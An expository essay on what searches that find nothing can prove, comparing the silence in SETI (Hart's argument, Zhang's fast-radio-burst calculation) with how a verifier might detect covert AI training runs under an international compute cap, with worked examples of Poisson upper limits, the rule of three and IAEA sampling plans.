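# Limits set by searches that find nothing: alien signals and covert AI training runs

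## The Fermi-Hart paradox and the problem of secret AI training

A search that does not find its target produces a null result. If the search was complete, the target is not there. But most searches cover only some of the places where the target might be, for some of the time, with instruments that can miss it, so it is much less clear what a null result implies. Astronomers have argued about this for decades in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Governments would face a similar problem if they agreed to limit the training of very large AI models and then had to check that nobody was training them in secret.

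### Fermi's question and Hart's argument

The Fermi-Hart paradox is the apparent conflict between the expectation that intelligent life is widespread in the Galaxy and the fact that humans see no evidence of it. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) bases this expectation on the Galaxy having had around a hundred billion stars and ten billion years in which intelligent life could arise.

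The Fermi-Hart paradox is named after two people who made different points. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "where is everybody?" at a lunch in Los Alamos in 1950 and never published on the subject. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, quotes letters that the three surviving lunch companions wrote in 1984. One of them, Herbert York, remembered Fermi suggesting that nobody had visited Earth because interstellar flight is impossible, or never worth the effort, or because technological civilisations do not last long enough to manage it. None of the three remembered Fermi doubting that extraterrestrials exist. The phrase "Fermi's paradox" seems to have first appeared in print in 1977, and Gray thinks the credit for the idea belongs to the astrophysicist Michael Hart.

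In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) started from the observation that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now, which he called "Fact A". He argued that if other civilisations existed, they would eventually have achieved space travel and colonised the Galaxy, much as humans colonised the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist. Hart knew that this conclusion required ruling out other explanations for Fact A, and he spent most of the paper rejecting four kinds.

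- **Physical:** interstellar travel is infeasible. Hart replied that at a tenth of the speed of light a ship would reach Sirius in 88 years, and that a nuclear-powered one would need to carry only about nine times its own weight in fuel.
- **Sociological:** the aliens prefer contemplation, or blow themselves up, or keep the Earth as a nature reserve. Any such habit would have to hold for every civilisation in the Galaxy and at every stage of its history, which Hart found implausible.
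- **Temporal:** they have not had time to get here.
- **Past visits:** they came and left. Hart objected that one would still need a reason why none of them came earlier and stayed, which leads back to the sociological explanations and their weakness.

Hart answered the temporal explanation, that aliens have not had time to reach us, with a calculation. Suppose a civilisation sends ships at a tenth of the speed of light to the hundred nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and each colony later does the same. With no pauses between trips, the frontier crosses most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses about as long as the voyages roughly double that. Hart rounded up generously to 2 million years, an interval that fits 5,000 times into the Galaxy's age of about 10 billion years. Lack of time could therefore explain the absence of aliens only if the first species able and willing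 to travel between the stars took some 5,000 intervals to appear and humans followed within one. Hart thought this coincidence highly unlikely. He concluded that humans are probably the first civilisation in the Galaxy, and that an extensive search for radio messages is "probably a waste of time and money".

The physicist Frank Tipler extended the argument to self-replicating machines in 1980. Gray recounts that Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler when he cancelled NASA's search programme for the following year. NASA restarted it, and Congress ended it again in 1993.

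The argument has weak points, however. Even if the Galaxy fills up quickly, the Earth must also be among the colonised worlds, and the colonies must last. In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2020) modelled a galaxy in which probes have a limited range, only some planetary systems are suitable for settlement, and settlements eventually die out. They agreed with Hart that the Galaxy fills readily, even under conservative assumptions. But once civilisations have finite lifetimes, new settlements balance extinctions, and for a range of parameters some suitable worlds are empty while others are inhabited. Large regions can stay unsettled for a long time. A very old visit to Earth might also have left no trace that geologists would have found by now. So, in at least some of their models, Fact A is compatible with a galaxy full of interstellar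 travellers.

### From missing visitors to missing signals

In another version of the paradox, the puzzle is why nobody has received a signal. The writer and astronomer David Brin called this the "Great Silence" in 1983. Researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) mostly listen for such signals with radio telescopes.

People often treat the two versions as one, but they rest on different kinds of evidence. Fact A takes very little searching to establish, since humans live all over the Earth and would presumably have noticed a colony. Small probes elsewhere in the solar system are a less clear case, as Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues point out, citing earlier work by Robert Freitas. Hart's argument depends on the calculation of how fast a galaxy can be settled, because Fact A would be unremarkable if crossing the galaxy took a hundred billion years.

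The speed of starships doesn't bear on the silence in the same way. A civilisation that never leaves home can still transmit, and whether humans should have heard it by now depends on its transmissions and on how many stars and frequencies astronomers have listened to, and for how long. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues argue that astronomers have covered only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so it is unwarranted to conclude, as some authors have, that we hear nobody because there is nobody. Wright and colleagues describe the failed searches as "very weak evidence" that no transmitting civilisations exist in the Milky Way.

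Gray goes further and holds that an incomplete search cannot be used as evidence of complete absence. This is right if it means that such a search cannot prove absence, but too strong if it means that the search has no evidential value. If transmitters were so common that even a brief survey should have picked up dozens, then a brief survey that picks up none is a good reason to think they are not that common. The astrophysicist Bing Zhang quantified this kind of reasoning in *A Quantitative Assessment of Communicating Extra-Terrestrial Intelligent Civilizations in the Galaxy* (2020). Zhang answered the signal version of the paradox by calculating how little even decades of listening would rule out, and concluded that humans have not observed for long enough. From here on, only the missing signals matter, because Hart's argument about visitors, sound or not, does not depend on how much anyone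 has searched with telescopes.

### Training runs and the case for limiting them

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Software feeds the model a large quantity of text or other data, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers. Each multiplication or addition of two numbers is a FLOP, and the size of a run is its total number of FLOP.

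Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so developers need large groups of specialised chips, each of which performs thousands of multiplications at once. A run that keeps 5,000 chips busy for 100 days takes 500,000 chip-days of work, which would occupy a single chip for almost 1,400 years, if the model fitted into its memory at all. The chips must also exchange intermediate results constantly, so an operator (the company or state that runs the chips) will normally house them together in a data centre with very fast connections. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, take large-scale use to mean thousands of AI chips for multiple months.

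Training is plausible to regulate in large part because it requires thousands of chips that must be housed somewhere and powered throughout the run, whereas anyone can copy a finished model onto a few disks. A rule aimed only at activity on that scale can also leave smaller users alone.

Baker and colleagues mention two risks that might lead governments to want a limit: advanced AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop, and humans could lose control of it. They also note that extreme shared dangers have led rival powers to cooperate before, in nuclear arms control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a group of states in capping the size of training runs until development can proceed without such risks, while people keep access to current, safe applications. In July 2026, more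 than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. This request is broader than a cap on training runs, since pacing might take some other form.

Baker and colleagues state that even a perfectly verified cap on FLOP would need a separate analysis to show that it addresses these dangers.

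A state that holds back while its rival presses on may end up at a strategic disadvantage and no safer. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact can work without trust, but only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Verification is meant to provide that confidence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification mechanisms as tools or procedures that give one side "greater confidence" that the other is keeping to the rules, usually because they would expose a breach. The verifier is the government or international body that does the checking. The definition leaves open how much confidence would be enough.

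As of December 2026, no international agreement appears to be in force that limits the size of training runs or requires anyone to monitor chips for them. The United States and China have so far agreed to much less. After a summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue to begin in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

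Domestic law is a little further along. California's SB 53 requires frontier companies to disclose evidence about their risk management and gives public bodies some power to check it, an approach that the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) examines. A state disclosure law still falls far short of two rival powers inspecting each other's data centres. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), a paper with both Chinese and Western authors, Shih, Song and colleagues conclude that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research, testing and engagement with officials and industry, so the verifier remains hypothetical for now.

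### What a verifier would have to show

A covert training run is a run above the agreed size that its operator hides from the verifier. The operator can disguise it as permitted work in a data centre the verifier knows about, or carry it out in one the verifier doesn't know about.

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job according to how operators use their chips. For declared uses, the verifier confirms that the models were made as the operator says and have the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, it confirms that the operator has accounted for all activity at known data centres, and that nobody is hiding data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Dividing the job by site is more convenient for judging what a search can show, because the verifier starts from a very different position at each.

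At declared data centres, which the operator has reported, the verifier has an address and a count of the chips but does not know what the chips have been doing. It can examine some of them, or compare the building's electricity use with the reported work. Unlike an astronomer, the verifier can also presume a violation if an operator refuses to cooperate, as Baker and colleagues note happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

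Undeclared data centres offer no such starting point. The verifier does not know where they are or how many there are, and the number may well be zero. Without a list of sites, it cannot inspect a random tenth of them. Success at one task also cannot make up for failure at the other, since perfect accounting at every declared site is of little use if the forbidden run is taking place at an undeclared one.

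Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of tool for verifying compliance: security features built into the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could verify compliance on its own once fully developed. But they expect that operators could get around the hardware methods until much more research is done, and they say it is unclear how well the methods that rely on people would work. A verifier that started work soon would therefore have gaps in what it could detect.

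Suppose, then, that it looks for a year and finds nothing. Like a radio astronomer after a year of silence, it must decide what to conclude from an incomplete search. The search can set a limit on the number of targets, because if there had been more than a certain number, it would very probably have found at least one. It cannot show that there were none. If incomplete searches taught us nothing, verification would be pointless, because no state is likely to open every building to its rival all the time. Zhang calculated a limit of this kind for alien radio bursts, and one can try the same calculation for chips and data centres. Zhang's paper does not discuss AI, and the comparison with covert training is this report's own. The comparison may fail in places, most obviously because an operator with something to hide will try to avoid being found.

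## How a search that finds nothing sets a limit

To set a limit from a null result, researchers calculate how many detections the search would have made, on average, if the targets were as common as assumed.

### Expected detections

This average is the number of expected detections, written μ. For targets that show themselves as events, such as breakdowns or flashes of light, it is the product of four numbers:

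μ = rate × coverage × detection probability × time

The rate is the number of events per year in the whole area of interest. Coverage here is the share of that area that the search examines, since the last factor accounts for time. The detection probability is the chance that the search detects an event in the part it examines. Suppose ten events happen each year, and a search covers 5% of the area for two years and detects half of the events there. Then μ = 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so the expected number of detections is only half of one, even though twenty events took place.

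The chance of catching none depends only on μ. *Upper limits from counting experiments with multiple pipelines* (Sutton, 2009) derives it by dividing the search into a very large number of short intervals. With n intervals, each has a μ/n chance of containing a detection, so the chance that all are empty is (1 − μ/n)^n. As n grows, this approaches e^(−μ), where e is about 2.718. In the example it is e^(−0.5), or 61%, so finding nothing would not be surprising.

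The chance of finding nothing falls to 10% when μ reaches 2.3, and to 5% when μ reaches 3. A null result therefore rules out, at 90% confidence, any hypothesis under which the expected number of detections is more than 2.3. At 95% confidence the threshold is 3. Dividing the threshold by the other three factors gives a limit on the rate. In the example those factors multiply to 0.05, so the 95% limit is 3/0.05, or 60 events a year. The two-year search therefore can't rule out events that happen slightly more than once a week.

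Statisticians argue about confidence intervals, but for an upper limit of this kind "there really is not much ambiguity", according to *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (2025). Anyone planning a search can also use the threshold to work out in advance whether finding nothing would be informative. According to *Finding an Upper Limit in the Presence of Unknown Background*, no result can exclude, at 90% confidence, a hypothesis that predicts fewer than 2.3026 detections.

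"90% confidence" describes how often the procedure works. Sutton proves that if many teams ran identical experiments and each calculated its limit in this way, at least 90% of the limits would be at or above the true rate. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 90% chance of being below any particular limit, because that chance also depends on what one had reason to believe beforehand.

A single detection that might be a false alarm raises Sutton's 90% limit from 2.3 to 3.9 expected detections. Leaving false alarms out of the calculation still gives a valid limit, but a looser one than necessary. If a search should have produced three false alarms on average and produced none, the standard formula has no solution, because the chance of seeing nothing would be below 10% even if the true signal rate were zero. In practice, it would be sensible to check that the instrument was working.

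The formula also holds only if detections are independent. Suppose events come in batches of ten, and a search that catches one event in a batch always catches the other nine. An average of three detections is then an average of only 0.3 batches, so the chance of finding nothing is e^(−0.3), or 74%, instead of 5%. The simple formula would therefore give a limit ten times too strict.

### The rule of three

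The same reasoning works for a series of trials. If an event has probability p in each of n trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So after n trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on its probability is roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If a drug causes no case of liver failure among 1,500 patients, the risk is probably below 1 in 500.

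Drug-safety staff routinely use the rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions whenever a trial reports no harm: how thorough were the methods for detecting harm, and how many patients were studied for how long? The first question concerns the detection probability and the second concerns the amount of searching, which together determine μ. Using 3/n alone assumes that the doctors would have noticed every case.

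An upper limit is the highest frequency that the data don't contradict, rather than an estimate of the likely value, which may be far lower. A side effect that nobody has seen in 100 patients has an upper limit of 3%, while one seen ten times in 1,000 patients has an estimated frequency of 1%. Somebody who read both figures as frequencies would conclude that the unseen side effect is more common. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns of this kind of paradox. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that using the 95% bound in the calculations behind a decision, in order to be conservative, may backfire.

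### Searching a fixed list

Often the targets, if there are any, sit somewhere on a list of known places. Suppose the list has M sites, k of them contain targets, and an inspector visits n sites picked at random. Each target has a chance of 1 − n/M of escaping the visit, so the chance that all k escape is about (1 − n/M)^k. If the inspector is willing to accept a chance β of missing them all, the number of visits needed is about

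n = M(1 − β^(1/k))

Nuclear inspectors use this formula to decide how many containers to open. It appears in a 1982 manual on statistical methods by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The formula slightly overestimates the number of checks needed, because it treats the k targets as independent, while an inspector who never visits the same site twice needs fewer. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) list this overestimate among the method's limitations in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*. It seems to be small, since Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the exact calculation saves at most three samples in any case relevant to nuclear safeguards.

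With 10,000 sites and a 5% chance of missing everything, the formula gives these numbers, assuming that a visit always reveals a target:

| Targets on the list | Visits needed | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% |
| 2 | 7,764 | 78% |
| 10 | 2,589 | 26% |
| 100 | 295 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.3% |

An inspector who visits 295 sites and finds nothing can be confident that there are fewer than about a hundred targets. To be equally confident that there are none, the inspector must visit another 9,205 sites. A sparse search that finds nothing is therefore good evidence that targets are limited in number, but very poor evidence that there are none.

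The number of visits needed depends mostly on what fraction of targets the search is meant to rule out, and hardly at all on how long the list is. By the rule of three, about 300 visits should be enough to rule out that 1% of the sites are targets, whether the list has 10,000 sites or a million. But 1% of a million sites is 10,000 targets. How useful the limit is depends on how many targets it takes to do harm, and if one is enough, a limit expressed as a percentage is of little use.

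Nuclear inspectors avoid this difficulty because a diverter who wants enough material for a weapon must usually take it from many containers. In one IAEA example, a plant holds 12,000 items of low-enriched uranium, each containing 20 kg, and the inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kg. A diverter who empties whole items must empty 75 of them, so the question of whether anyone has taken 1,500 kg becomes a question of whether 75 items are empty. The inspectors need to open only 470 items, about 4%, for a 95% chance of finding at least one empty. If all 1,500 kg had been in one item, they would have had to open 11,400 for the same chance.

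The diverter might spread the theft over several storage areas, so that the chance of detection in each is low. The IAEA shows that this doesn't help if the inspectors choose the sample size for each area as though the whole theft had happened there. In a worked example, the diverter takes 400 kg from one area, 1,000 kg from a second and 100 kg from a third. The chances of escaping detection in these areas are 45%, 14% and 81% respectively. The diverter has to escape detection in all three, so the overall chance of escaping is the product of the three, about 5%.

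Inspectors sometimes aim for less than 95%. According to *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training course from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the IAEA aims for a 90% chance of detection for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and 50% for less sensitive material. At 50%, if a power plant has 100 fuel assemblies and a diverter would need 15 of them, inspectors have to measure only five. A null result then proves much less, since half of all such thefts would go undetected.

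### Two problems that more searching does not solve

A search that often misses targets can make up for it by going on longer, if the misses are due to chance. Suppose each look at a site has a 30% chance of revealing a target there, independently of the other looks. Five looks then have an 83% chance of finding it, and twenty have a 99.9% chance.

It doesn't work if some targets are of a kind that the method cannot register. Suppose that a share q of targets is invisible in this sense. The chance of finding a given target after n looks becomes

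(1 − q) × (1 − 0.7^n)

and this never exceeds 1 − q, however large n is. If a fifth of targets are invisible, five looks give a detection probability of 67% and twenty give 79.9%. The next thousand looks would add less than a tenth of a percentage point. Power metering at data centres, discussed later, has a measured ceiling of this kind.

The IAEA's manual similarly distinguishes random measurement errors from systematic ones. Taking more samples makes random errors less important but does not shrink systematic errors, so some detection goals are unattainable with a given instrument. For example, if a diverter takes less from each container than the instrument's typical error, inspectors will not detect the loss, according to Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*. To detect it, inspectors need a further set of samples and a more sensitive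 instrument.

An invisible share weakens a limit on numbers less, provided its size is known. If a fifth of all events are invisible, the limit on the total is a quarter higher than the limit on the visible ones. If ten targets each have a 20% chance of being invisible, independently of one another, the chance of missing all ten is only about one in ten million. But if one organisation built all ten to the same design, they are probably all visible or all invisible, in which case the chance of missing all ten is 20%. If nobody knows the invisible share, the search limits only the number of visible targets.

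The second problem arises when the target is somewhere the list leaves out. Such a place has zero coverage, so it adds nothing to μ however many targets it contains. An inspector could visit all 10,000 listed sites with a perfect instrument, find nothing, and learn nothing about an unlisted 10,001st site. Extrapolating from the listed sites to the missing ones requires a reason to think they are alike, and they probably aren't if the people who drew up the list had something to hide.

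Both problems are hard to notice from the search results, because a search with a ceiling repeatedly finds nothing, just as a search of an empty space would. Information about q, or about what the list omits, has to come from another source, such as trials with planted targets or a second method with different blind spots.

### How far a null result should change one's mind

An upper limit separates the numbers that fit the data from those that don't. Somebody who has to act usually wants to know how likely it is that a target exists at all. For this one needs a prior probability p, meaning the probability one assigned to the target's existence before the search, and the detection probability d of the search as a whole. If the search produces no false alarms, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a target exists despite the null result:

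p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If 100 of 1,000 situations that look alike beforehand contain a target, the prior is 10%. Searching all of them with a 5% detection probability finds five targets. Of the 995 searches that find nothing, 95 (9.5%) have missed a target, so the searcher has learned very little. With a 95% detection probability, the searches find 95 targets, and only five of the remaining 905 situations contain one, so finding nothing lowers the probability from 10% to about 0.6%.

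The prior still matters after a good search. After the same search with a 95% detection probability, somebody who began at 50% would end at 4.8%, about nine times as high as somebody who began at 10%. Two people who agree on everything about a search can therefore still disagree about whether its result is reassuring.

Invisible targets also limit how far a search that finds nothing can lower the probability that a target exists. If a fifth of targets are invisible, the detection probability d cannot rise above 80%, and someone who started at 10% can never get below 2.2% by searching longer with the same method. For a target in a place the search leaves out, d is zero and the probability stays at 10%.

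### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

People often quote "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" against anyone who draws conclusions from a null result. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the phrase to an 1895 dispute among geologists about boulders in England that did not match the local rock. Henry Howorth thought that Danish pirates had brought some of them as anchors. A glacier would have left a ridge of debris at its furthest point, he argued, and he asked where that ridge was. Thomas Sheppard replied that somebody had already identified a possible ridge, and that its absence would prove nothing anyway. He quoted the phrase in support and credited it to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

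Two years later, Bell himself argued from a lack of evidence. Some geologists believed that the sea had once covered the land and that drifting ice had dropped the boulders. Bell objected that a sea that high would have left traces all over the country, and there were hardly any. His two positions are compatible if the strength of such an argument depends on how much evidence one should have expected to find.

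More recent philosophers have worked this out with probabilities. In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) proves that a failed search lowers the probability that a thing exists, as long as one wasn't already certain that it does, one actually looked, and the evidence was more likely to turn up if the thing exists than if it doesn't. For example, the absence of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend staying there always covers up bear tracks, d is zero and the absence of tracks is no longer evidence, because there would be none whether or not a bear had visited.

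Stephens acknowledges that the proof gives only the direction of the change, not its size. If the detection probability d is known, a null result multiplies the odds that the target exists by 1 − d. The odds fall by 5% when d is 5%, and by 95% when d is 95%. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose 2009 account Brewer summarises, attributes the slogan's popularity to cases like the first, where a null result makes so little difference that "it often seems harmless to say that it makes no difference".

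The slogan is false as a general rule. It is exactly right only when the search had no chance of success, and approximately right when the chance was slight. It is badly wrong for a thorough search, because someone who followed it would leave their estimate at 10% when it should have dropped to 0.6%.

Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, raises a more serious difficulty in a reply to Sober. Suppose an expedition looks for fossils of a species that may never have existed. Finding one would settle the matter, however likely or unlikely the find was. If the expedition finds none, the conclusion depends on how likely it was to find one had the species existed. That probability depends on where the animals lived, how often their bones fossilized, and other matters on which experts disagree. Strevens argues that without an agreed detection probability, there is no way to choose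 between concluding that the species probably never existed and concluding that we have not looked nearly hard enough.

This is a good objection to many arguments from silence, but it applies to some more than others. An inspector who picks sites at random from a list knows the chance that any listed site will be in the sample, because the inspector sets it. The inspector may still be unsure whether a visit would reveal the target and whether the list is complete. Planting targets can measure, at least in part, how often visits reveal them, but there is no comparable test of whether the list is complete.

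Brewer defends arguments from absence even where nobody had much chance of finding the evidence. For example, certain rocks that form where one tectonic plate slides under another are missing from the older geological record. Some geologists infer that plate tectonics had not yet begun, while others think erosion destroyed the rocks. Brewer argues that the absence is worth taking seriously because doing so leads geologists to investigate whether such rocks would have survived. That seems right as advice about research, but it gives no reason to be more confident that plate tectonics started late until somebody has investigated and has a better estimate of the detection probability.

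## The observing-time argument for the absence of alien signals

Telescope searches can set an upper limit on how often alien signals reach Earth. Learning anything about the senders from that limit also requires estimates of how many senders there are and what fraction of their signals humans could pick up. Zhang estimated both, starting from the Drake equation.

### How many civilisations might be transmitting

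The astronomer Frank Drake wrote his equation in 1961 to estimate N, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that are releasing detectable signals. The equation multiplies the rate at which suitable stars form by factors for planets, life, intelligence and technology, and by the number of years a civilisation transmits.

Zhang thought it more natural to begin with the stars that exist today, since the question is who is transmitting now. Some of their planets will sooner or later produce a communicating civilisation. To estimate how many have one at the moment, Zhang used ratios of lifetimes. If life lasts for 80% of a planet's existence, a planet observed at a random moment has an 80% chance of having life. Similar ratios give the chance that a living planet has intelligent life, and that this intelligent life is communicating. In the product of the three ratios the intermediate lifetimes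 cancel, which leaves the lifetime of a communicating civilisation (L_c) divided by the lifetime of its planet (L_p):

N = stars × share with stable planets × promising planets per system × (L_c / L_p)

| Factor | Zhang's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the Galaxy | 250 billion | A commonly quoted estimate |
| Share with stable planets | 0.5 | Roughly the share of stars without a companion star |
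| Promising planets per system | 0.001 | A guess, with an upper limit of about 0.1 from planet surveys |
| L_c / L_p | 0.0001 | A guess, equivalent to 100,000 to a million years of communicating |

The product is 12,500 civilisations. Astronomers have measured enough to support the first two values, but the other two could be wrong by many factors of ten. Humans have had the technology to communicate for about a century. If that were typical, and planets lasted ten billion years, the formula would give about one civilisation. Zhang acknowledges this uncertainty, and the 12,500 is best read as an example.

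### From civilisations to signals

The next step connects N to something a telescope can measure:

signals per year at Earth = N × ξ × signals per year from each civilisation

Here ξ (xi) is the fraction of signals that humans could detect. Zhang calculates it as the share of the sky that a sender's beam covers, multiplied by (d/10,000)², where d is the greatest distance in parsecs at which humans could detect the signal. A parsec is 3.26 light-years, and 10,000 parsecs is roughly the scale of the Galaxy. The distance is squared because the Galaxy is flat, so the number of stars within range grows with the area around the Earth.

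The rate at Earth includes signals from the whole sky at all times, so astronomers first have to correct their results for the parts of the sky and the times they did not observe.

The emission rate has to refer to a particular kind of signal. Zhang chose radio signals that imitate fast radio bursts (FRBs), flashes that last about a millisecond and nearly all come from other galaxies. Around 10,000 bright FRBs occur across the whole sky every day. Any civilisation with radio telescopes would probably be studying them already, so a sender could expect its imitations to reach observers with suitable instruments. A flash that short also uses less energy than a long broadcast of the same brightness.

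A burst that observers across the Galaxy could detect would still take an enormous amount of energy. In 1974, astronomers at the Arecibo radio telescope sent a message of under three minutes towards a star cluster 25,000 light-years away. Zhang calculates that it will be so faint on arrival that any inhabitants would need a telescope much larger than a planet to detect it. The burst would take about a hundred billion times as much energy as that message, comparable to converting 100 kilograms of matter entirely into energy. No known physical law forbids this, but humans can't do it.

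Zhang suggests that a sender might save energy by confining the burst to a flat fan along the plane of the Galaxy, where most of the stars are. Such a fan covers about a thousandth of the sender's sky, so Zhang sets ξ to 10⁻³ for a burst detectable across the whole Galaxy.

### The limit and Zhang's conclusion

Suppose that astronomers watch the whole sky for a decade and detect no artificial burst. Zhang reads this as a limit of 0.1 signals a year at Earth. With 12,500 civilisations and a ξ of 10⁻³, the limit on the average civilisation is

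0.1 / (12,500 × 0.001) = 0.008 bursts a year

or slightly less than one a century. If the senders are less advanced and their bursts are detectable only within 100 parsecs, ξ falls to 10⁻⁷, and the same silent decade gives a limit of 80 bursts a year.

Zhang doubts that an average civilisation would be desperate enough to communicate that it would send more than 80 bursts a year. Even the stricter limit, which requires every civilisation to be able to broadcast across the Galaxy, allows a burst every 125 years. We should therefore expect silence, and the answer to the Fermi-Hart paradox is that "we simply have not observed long enough yet". Zhang thinks that decades or even centuries of dedicated monitoring would probably not change this, though thousands of years of silence might. The paradox would be weaker still for signals of an unspecified kind, because there would be far more possibilities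 to search.

### What a silent decade would rule out

A silent decade excludes a rate of 0.1 signals a year with only 63% confidence. At that rate, the expected number of detections in a decade, μ, would be 1, and the chance of detecting nothing would be 37%. For 95% confidence, μ has to be 3, which raises the limit at Earth to 0.3 a year and the limit per civilisation to 0.024 a year, or about one burst every 42 years. Excluding 0.1 a year with 95% confidence would take thirty silent years. This correction helps Zhang's case, because it means the silence rules out less.

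Nobody has yet done a search as good as the one in the example. *STARE2* (Bochenek, McKenna and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the closest attempts, which used a pair of simple antennas in California to watch 29% of the sky for very bright bursts. To measure how often the system missed a burst, the team added 5,484 artificial pulses to the data from one station, and the software found 74% of them. Since both stations had to register a burst, the detection probability was about 55%. The search found nothing in 200 days. Dividing 3 by the product of the sky fraction, the detection probability and the observing time in years gives a limit of about 35 bursts a year over the whole sky. This is close to the published limit of 40, which is 400 times Zhang's 0.1.

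It also applies only to bursts above about 300,000 janskys (a unit of brightness in radio astronomy). Zhang's hypothetical senders aim for about one jansky at 10,000 parsecs. Since brightness falls with the square of distance, STARE2 would have detected such a burst only within about 20 parsecs. Zhang's example requires both sensitivity and a view of the whole sky, but antennas that cover much of the sky at once are less sensitive.

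Astronomers could also mistake an artificial burst for a natural one if it was closely imitated, since natural bursts do occur in the Galaxy, though rarely. In April 2020 STARE2 and a Canadian telescope detected a natural burst from a magnetar, a strongly magnetised dead star, inside the Milky Way. It was STARE2's only detection in 448 days of observing, according to *Galactic Radio Explorer* (2021), the proposal for a successor. Shila, Niedbalski and colleagues (2025) reported in *GReX* that the successor had five stations running and that there had been no further detections. Zhang expects senders to prevent confusion with natural bursts by arranging their own in a series that encodes information. If they don't, a search might record their signals and still count as a null result.

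### Few civilisations or quiet ones

Even a perfect search of this kind limits only the product of N, ξ and the emission rate. After a silent decade, that product is below 0.3 a year at 95% confidence. Any limit on the emission rate alone depends on what one assumes about the other two factors:

| 95% limit on bursts per civilisation per year | ξ = 10⁻² | ξ = 10⁻³ | ξ = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1,250 | 0.024 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
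| N = 12,500 | 0.0024 | 0.024 | 0.24 |
| N = 125,000 | 0.00024 | 0.0024 | 0.024 |

A tenfold change in either N or ξ changes the limit tenfold, and a rise in one can offset a proportional fall in the other. The same observations are compatible with 125,000 civilisations whose signals rarely reach us, with 1,250 whose signals reach us a hundred times as easily, and with no civilisations at all.

Zhang assumes the figure of 12,500 civilisations rather than deriving it, and the calculation shows that silence would be unsurprising if they seldom transmitted. The silence is still evidence for an empty galaxy, but its strength depends on the emission rate, which Zhang says is not easy to estimate. With a ξ of 10⁻³ and one burst per civilisation per century, we would expect an average of 1.25 detections in a decade, and the chance of silence would be 29%. At one burst a year, the average would be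 125, and a silent decade would be overwhelming evidence against 12,500 civilisations transmitting at that rate. At one burst per thousand years, the chance of silence would be 88%, and we would have learned very little from it. Zhang's conclusion therefore depends on civilisations rarely spending so much energy on being noticed, which seems reasonable but is a judgment about alien motives rather than a result from astronomy.

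Both values of ξ are also open to doubt. The value of 10⁻³ looks too low for the fan-shaped beam that Zhang describes. The fan covers a thousandth of the sender's sky, but the sender aims it along the plane of the Galaxy, and the Sun lies close to that plane. If the fan covered the plane, most of the bursts would reach Earth and ξ would be closer to 1. A decade without a detection would then limit the average civilisation to about one burst in 40,000 years, and the silence would be much harder to dismiss.

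With a ξ of 10⁻⁷, the formula errs in the opposite direction and sets a limit that is too strict. It treats every burst as having its own small chance of reaching us, but if a civilisation is too far away for us to detect one burst, we can't detect any of its others. On Zhang's figures, an average of 1.25 civilisations lie within 100 parsecs, and there is a 29% chance that none do. In that case we would detect nothing, however often more distant civilisations transmitted. Silence at this range therefore can't exclude any emission rate at 95% confidence, so there should be no upper limit where the formula gives 80 a year.

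### Calculations that make more of the silence

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, conclude that if technological civilisations are common, they typically last no more than about 5,000 years. They assume that the Galaxy has about a million habitable planets and that each produces one such civilisation at some point in 5 billion years. They take the absence of contact to mean that the expected number of civilisations in existence at any time is at most one. Dividing 5 billion years by a million civilisations then gives an average lifespan of at most 5,000 years. They consider anything from 100,000 to 10 million habitable planets plausible. The limit would be 50,000 years for the lowest number of planets and 500 years for the highest.

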